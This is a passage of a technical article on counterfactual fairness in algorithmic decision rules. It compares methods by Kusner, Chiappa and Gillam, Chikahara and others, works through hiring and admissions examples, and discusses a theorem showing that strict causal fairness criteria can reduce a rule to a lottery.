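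Sometimes no useful inputs remain after excluding those that a protected attribute influences. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict law students' first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades, but they believed that race and sex had influenced both of these inputs.

### Limiting the effect in every subgroup

A developer can also keep sex as an input and require

−ε ≤ τ(x) ≤ ε for every x

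With ε = 0 and squared error, the result is again 30 percent for everyone. With ε = 0.05, the rule accepts 32.5 percent of type 1 men and 27.5 percent of type 1 women. The acceptance rates for type 2 don't change, because the original rule already met the limit there. The limit also protects a sex that is rare within a type. If type 2 had only 50 men, they would keep their 30 percent chance of acceptance, whereas the constraint on the average cut it to 3.5 percent.

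For the direct effect, the developer can check the limit with a paired test. The limit should apply to every combination of inputs the rule uses, so that effects cannot cancel out within a subgroup.

Indirect effects are harder to limit. If x includes a characteristic that sex influences, such as the number of children, the developer must make an assumption about individuals to calculate τ(x).

### Reconstructing each person's characteristics

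Kusner and colleagues make that assumption in the form of a causal model, and train the rule in four steps:

1. Write down how sex and unobserved background factors U produce each characteristic.
2. Infer U for everyone in the records. If the records do not determine it exactly, draw many plausible values.
3. Train the rule to predict the outcome from U and from characteristics that sex does not influence.
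4. For a new applicant, infer U in the same way and average the predictions.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tests two models on data from 21,790 law students. In the first, an unobserved quantity called knowledge affects test scores and grades. The second predicts each student's test score and earlier grades from race and sex, and treats the remainder as the background factor. The typical error in predicted first-year grades was 0.929 with the first model and 0.918 with the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex.

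Chiappa and Gillam correct characteristics only for the influence that travels along unfair pathways. Suppose being a man adds a fixed amount to some characteristic through an unfair pathway. Their method subtracts that amount from every man's value, adjusts any later characteristics that depend on it, and then treats the man as a woman along the direct route from sex to the prediction. In a linear model, this equals subtracting the unfair effect from the ordinary prediction. Unlike Nabi and Shpitser's averaging, this correction keeps whatever is specific to the person.

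*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a newer approach that averages two predictions for each person, one from their actual characteristics and one from those reconstructed for the other sex. Each prediction is weighted by how common that sex is, so the average is the same whichever version of the person is real. For a type 1 applicant under the original rule, the average would be 30 percent, halfway between 10 and 50 percent.

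### When the effect of sex is not a fixed amount

These corrections work only if the reconstruction is right. Suppose coaching raises men's test scores by 20 percent, so a person who would score U as a woman would score 1.2U as a man. If U averages 50, women average 50 and men 60. A model in which sex adds a fixed amount will subtract ten points from every man's score.

A man who scored 72 gets a corrected score of 62, although he would have scored 60 as a woman. A man who scored 48 gets 38, although he would have scored 40. The error is 0.2(U − 50), so a method meant to protect individuals favours strong men and disfavours weak ones, and the effects again average zero. With a cut-off of 61, the first man gets an offer only because he is a man.

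Dividing men's scores by 1.2 would solve the problem here. Men's scores are more spread out than women's, which suggests this correction, but the data are not enough to establish that each man would have kept the same rank as a woman. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) replaces hand-written equations with neural networks, which can represent far more than fixed shifts, but a better fit does not make the reconstructed individuals correct.

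Chikahara and colleagues criticise Chiappa and Gillam's method for assuming additive noise, meaning that each characteristic is a function of its recorded causes plus an independent background term. Their counterexample is an equation for an applicant's number of children, D = A + U_D·Q, in which the background factor U_D multiplies qualifications, Q. But being a man adds exactly one child in this equation, so subtracting one from a man's total correctly gives the number he would have had as a woman. Their simulated data have the same feature, yet Chiappa and Gillam's method left large differences between subgroup effects. This may be partly due to the implementation, which, as Chikahara and colleagues describe it, drew each applicant's background factor from the general distribution instead of inferring it from that applicant's record.

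Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, try to avoid using the equations. They train one neural network to summarise each person's characteristics and two others to predict the outcome, one from the summary alone and one from the summary plus the sensitive attribute. Training continues until the second predictor does hardly any better than the first.

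The attribute can still influence the summary. Suppose past employers reacted to the number of children a person had but never directly to sex. Once that number is known, sex adds nothing to the prediction, so the summary can contain the number itself. If a woman would have had more children as a man, the rule will then treat her differently from how it would have treated her as a man.

### Penalising an upper bound

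Chikahara and colleagues wanted a guarantee for individuals that does not require reconstructing anyone. Their method uses only α and β, the shares of people who would get an offer as women and as men, which can be estimated under the usual assumptions. It relies on the bound mentioned earlier, twice the share for independent draws:

share decided differently ≤ 2[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)]

The proof starts from the tighter bound given earlier, min(α + β, 2 − α − β). We can assume α + β is at most 1, because otherwise swapping "offer" and "rejection" makes it so without changing either side of the inequality. The tighter bound is then α + β, and the right-hand side of the inequality is 2(α + β) − 4αβ, so it remains to show that α + β ≥ 4αβ. Since α + β is between 0 and 1, it is at least as large as its square, (α + β)². That square equals 4αβ + (α − β)², so it is at least 4αβ.

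To train a rule, Chikahara and colleagues minimise

average prediction error + λ·[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor of 2. They estimate α and β as weighted averages of the rule's own acceptance probabilities, using the same kind of weights as the constraint on the average. The penalty is a smooth function of α and β, so standard training software can minimise it along with the prediction error.

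If unmeasured common causes mean that α and β can only be narrowed to ranges, the penalty can use the ends of those ranges. In one simulation, this brought the unfair effects closer to zero and lowered accuracy from 96.1 to 95.7 percent. The researchers later extended the method to cases where the causal graph itself is uncertain.

### What the experiments found

Chikahara and colleagues tested the method on simulated hiring data and two public data sets. The German credit data describe 1,000 loan applicants, and the task is to predict who is a good credit risk. The unfair pathways are the direct one from sex and those through finances, such as savings. The Adult data come from the US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The unfair pathways are the direct one from sex and those through marital status.

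The researchers measured unfairness in four ways: the average unfair effect, the standard deviation of the subgroup effects, the upper bound, and the share decided differently. The second and fourth require a full causal model, so they could calculate these only for the simulated data. Test accuracy on the real data was as follows:

| Method | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.0% | 83.2% |
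| Zero average effect (Nabi and Shpitser) | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Corrected characteristics (Chiappa and Gillam) | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on the upper bound | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| Dropping inputs on unfair pathways | 73.0% | 74.7% |

The German test set had only 100 people, so each percentage point represents one applicant. The differences on these data were not statistically significant in a second run with a simpler model.

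On the simulated data, constraining the average effect brought it close to zero, but subgroup effects still varied and the rule still made different decisions for some people because of their sex. On the Adult data, strengthening the constraint lowered the average effect, but the upper bound stayed high. Chikahara and colleagues say this casts doubt on whether the predictions are fair to each individual. The simulated results are better evidence of remaining unfairness, because the bound can be high even when a rule treats everyone fairly.

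With the new penalty, all the measures that could be calculated were close to zero. In a further simulation, the trained rule decided about 5 percent of people's cases differently. Using the true share of such cases as the penalty, which is possible only with simulated data, reduced this to 2.6 percent.

### Why a fair rule can get a bad score

The penalty is zero only if α and β are both 0 or both 1. Chikahara and colleagues give this as the reason the method guarantees fairness to individuals. But it also means that the rule must reject nearly everyone or accept nearly everyone when sex has no fair route to the decision.

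Consider a rule that ignores sex and accepts half of all applicants. It has no unfair effect on anybody, yet α and β are both 0.5 and the bound is 1, the highest value possible for a rule with equal rates. An employer who hires 10 percent of men and no women gets a bound of only 0.2. The penalty has the same form as the rate of changed decisions between two independent runs of a program, so it splits in the same way:

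α(1 − β) + β(1 − α) = (α − β)² + [α(1 − α) + β(1 − β)]

The first part measures unfairness, but the second is much larger in most realistic cases and depends only on how far the acceptance rates are from 0 and 1. For the 1,000 applicants, the bound is 0.88 under the original rule. It is 0.84 both under the rule with effects of +0.2 and −0.2 and under a rule that accepts 30 percent of applicants regardless of sex.

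Training with the penalty can therefore lower the bound without making the rule fairer. If the developer starts from the original rule, measures error by the mean squared change in acceptance rates and sets λ to 0.2, the best rule is:

| | Men | Women | Effect of being a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 33.9% | 0% | +0.34 |
| Type 2 | 13.9% | 19.6% | −0.06 |

The bound falls from 0.88 to 0.58, mostly because the number of offers falls from 300 to 168. The mean absolute subgroup effect is still 0.2, and women of type 1 no longer get any offers. At λ = 0.5 the rule is fair to individuals because it rejects everyone, which makes it useless to the employer.

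Something similar seems to have happened with the Adult data. *uci census codebook* lists 45,222 people with complete records, of whom 75.22 percent earned $50,000 or less. Chikahara and colleagues used 44,871 people and reported an accuracy of 75.2 percent with both a neural network and a simpler model. A program that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate. This does not prove that the trained rule made the same prediction for everyone, but a penalty that had pushed the bound close to zero would be expected to have that effect. Two of the other methods, correcting characteristics and dropping inputs, were less accurate than such a program.

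The result on the simulated hiring data needs a different explanation, because the simpler version of the penalised rule was right 78 percent of the time. Predicting the same outcome for everyone would be right only a little more than half the time, since roughly half of the applicants get offers under the equations that generated the data.

This is possible because strength is a fair criterion in that example, and α and β describe decisions at the strength people would have had as women. If both are zero, the rule rejects all the women but can still accept men who are stronger than they would have been as women. The rule has no unfair effect by the chosen definition, but an employer who adopted it would want to be very sure that it is fair for gender to affect decisions through strength.

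### Applying the bound within subgroups

The penalty works better if the developer calculates it within each subgroup and averages the results. It can then be zero when the rule accepts everyone in some subgroups and no one in others. Suppose half the applicants have experience, and a rule accepts exactly those applicants, whatever their sex. The overall bound is 1, but the average of the bounds for applicants with and without experience is zero.

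Using subgroups also helps the penalty detect opposite effects. The bound within each job type is 0.88 for the rule with effects of +0.2 and −0.2, and stays at 0.84 for the rule that accepts 30 percent of everyone. Training with the subgroup penalty and λ = 0.2 gives an acceptance rate of 17 percent for both sexes in type 2, and the effect in type 1 falls to 0.29. But the total number of offers still drops to about 167, because job type is a weak predictor of who should be hired and the penalty still pushes acceptance rates towards zero.

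Penalising only (α(x) − β(x))² in each subgroup avoids this. In the example, a stronger penalty brings the rates for type 1 men and women together at 30 percent, without changing the rates for type 2 or the total number of offers. However, this penalty loses the bound's guarantee against effects that cancel within a subgroup. For direct effects, the developer can restore that guarantee by making the subgroups as detailed as the rule's inputs and using the same random number whatever the applicant's sex. For effects through characteristics such as the number of children, the guarantee still requires some assumption about individuals.

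### A theorem that leaves only a lottery

A requirement strict enough to protect individuals may leave very few rules to choose from. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that one causal criterion can force a college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

In the example, the college sees only an applicant's race and test score. Counterfactual fairness, or its version for unfair pathways only, requires that for every combination of race and score, the chance of admission equal the average chance the same applicants would have had if their race had been different.

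This leads to a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission. Suppose the highest chance for any combination of group and score is 60 percent. Had the applicants with that combination belonged to the other group, they would have had a variety of scores, and their chances across those scores must average 60 percent. Since no combination has a higher chance, every score in the other group must carry a chance of exactly 60 percent. Everyone in the first group would therefore have had a 60 percent chance as a member of the other group, so the criterion requires that they have it now.

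The theorem assumes a finite number of combinations of characteristics, all of which occur. It then considers some feature Z of the applicant's record and imposes two conditions:

1. Changing the sensitive attribute along the chosen pathways does not change Z.
2. Among people with the same Z, someone with any given characteristics could, as a member of another group, have had any of the characteristics found in that group.

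If both hold, a fair rule can depend only on Z. In the college example, no recorded feature meets the first condition, so the only fair rule is a lottery. If the college also recorded age, and age had no causal connection to race, it could admit people by age but not by test score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found that other policies admitting the same number of students as the lottery produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. They also prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a rule that satisfies this kind of criterion is worse than some other policy for every decision-maker who values graduation and either favors diversity or is indifferent to it.

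### Ways around the theorem

The second condition is the easiest to dispute. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if changing race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, which is the assumption behind Kusner and colleagues' equation X = A + U. The college could then satisfy the criterion by using a different cut-off for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such exact shifts are rare in practice. If they are right, the theorem is also a problem for methods that infer ability from scores, because an estimate of ability is still calculated from the applicant's race and score.

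Better records can also help. Suppose the college considers the effect of race on academic preparation fair and objects only to bias in the test. If it could measure preparation directly, that measurement would meet the first condition, and the college could admit the best-prepared students. The college ends up with a lottery partly because it has only a biased test score.

Another option is a weaker criterion, such as one based on Nabi and Shpitser's average effect. The theorem does not apply to that criterion, but Nilforoshan and colleagues show that rules satisfying such criteria are typically still worse than the alternatives. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) weaken the criterion less. They assume that a student's ability can be calculated exactly from the record, and that chance events, such as a distracting neighbour,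 also affect the student's work. They redraw these chance events both when the student's sex is changed and when it is kept the same. Counterfactual fairness then requires predicted grades to have the same distribution for men and women at each level of ability.

This allows much more than a lottery. Suppose that at one level of ability, women's predicted grades are spread evenly between 50 and 60 and men's between 60 and 70. A woman with a prediction of 53 ranks above 30 percent of the women at her level, and a man with the same rank has a prediction of 63. If the groups are equally large, the method gives both of them the average, 58. The method can correct an existing model without retraining it. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many records.

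The guarantee covers students of equal ability as a group. If the woman who ranks above 30 percent of women had been a man, she might have ranked above 80 percent of men, and her corrected prediction would then have been 63 instead of 58. Other women at her level would have received lower predictions if they had been men, and at each level of ability these gains and losses average zero.
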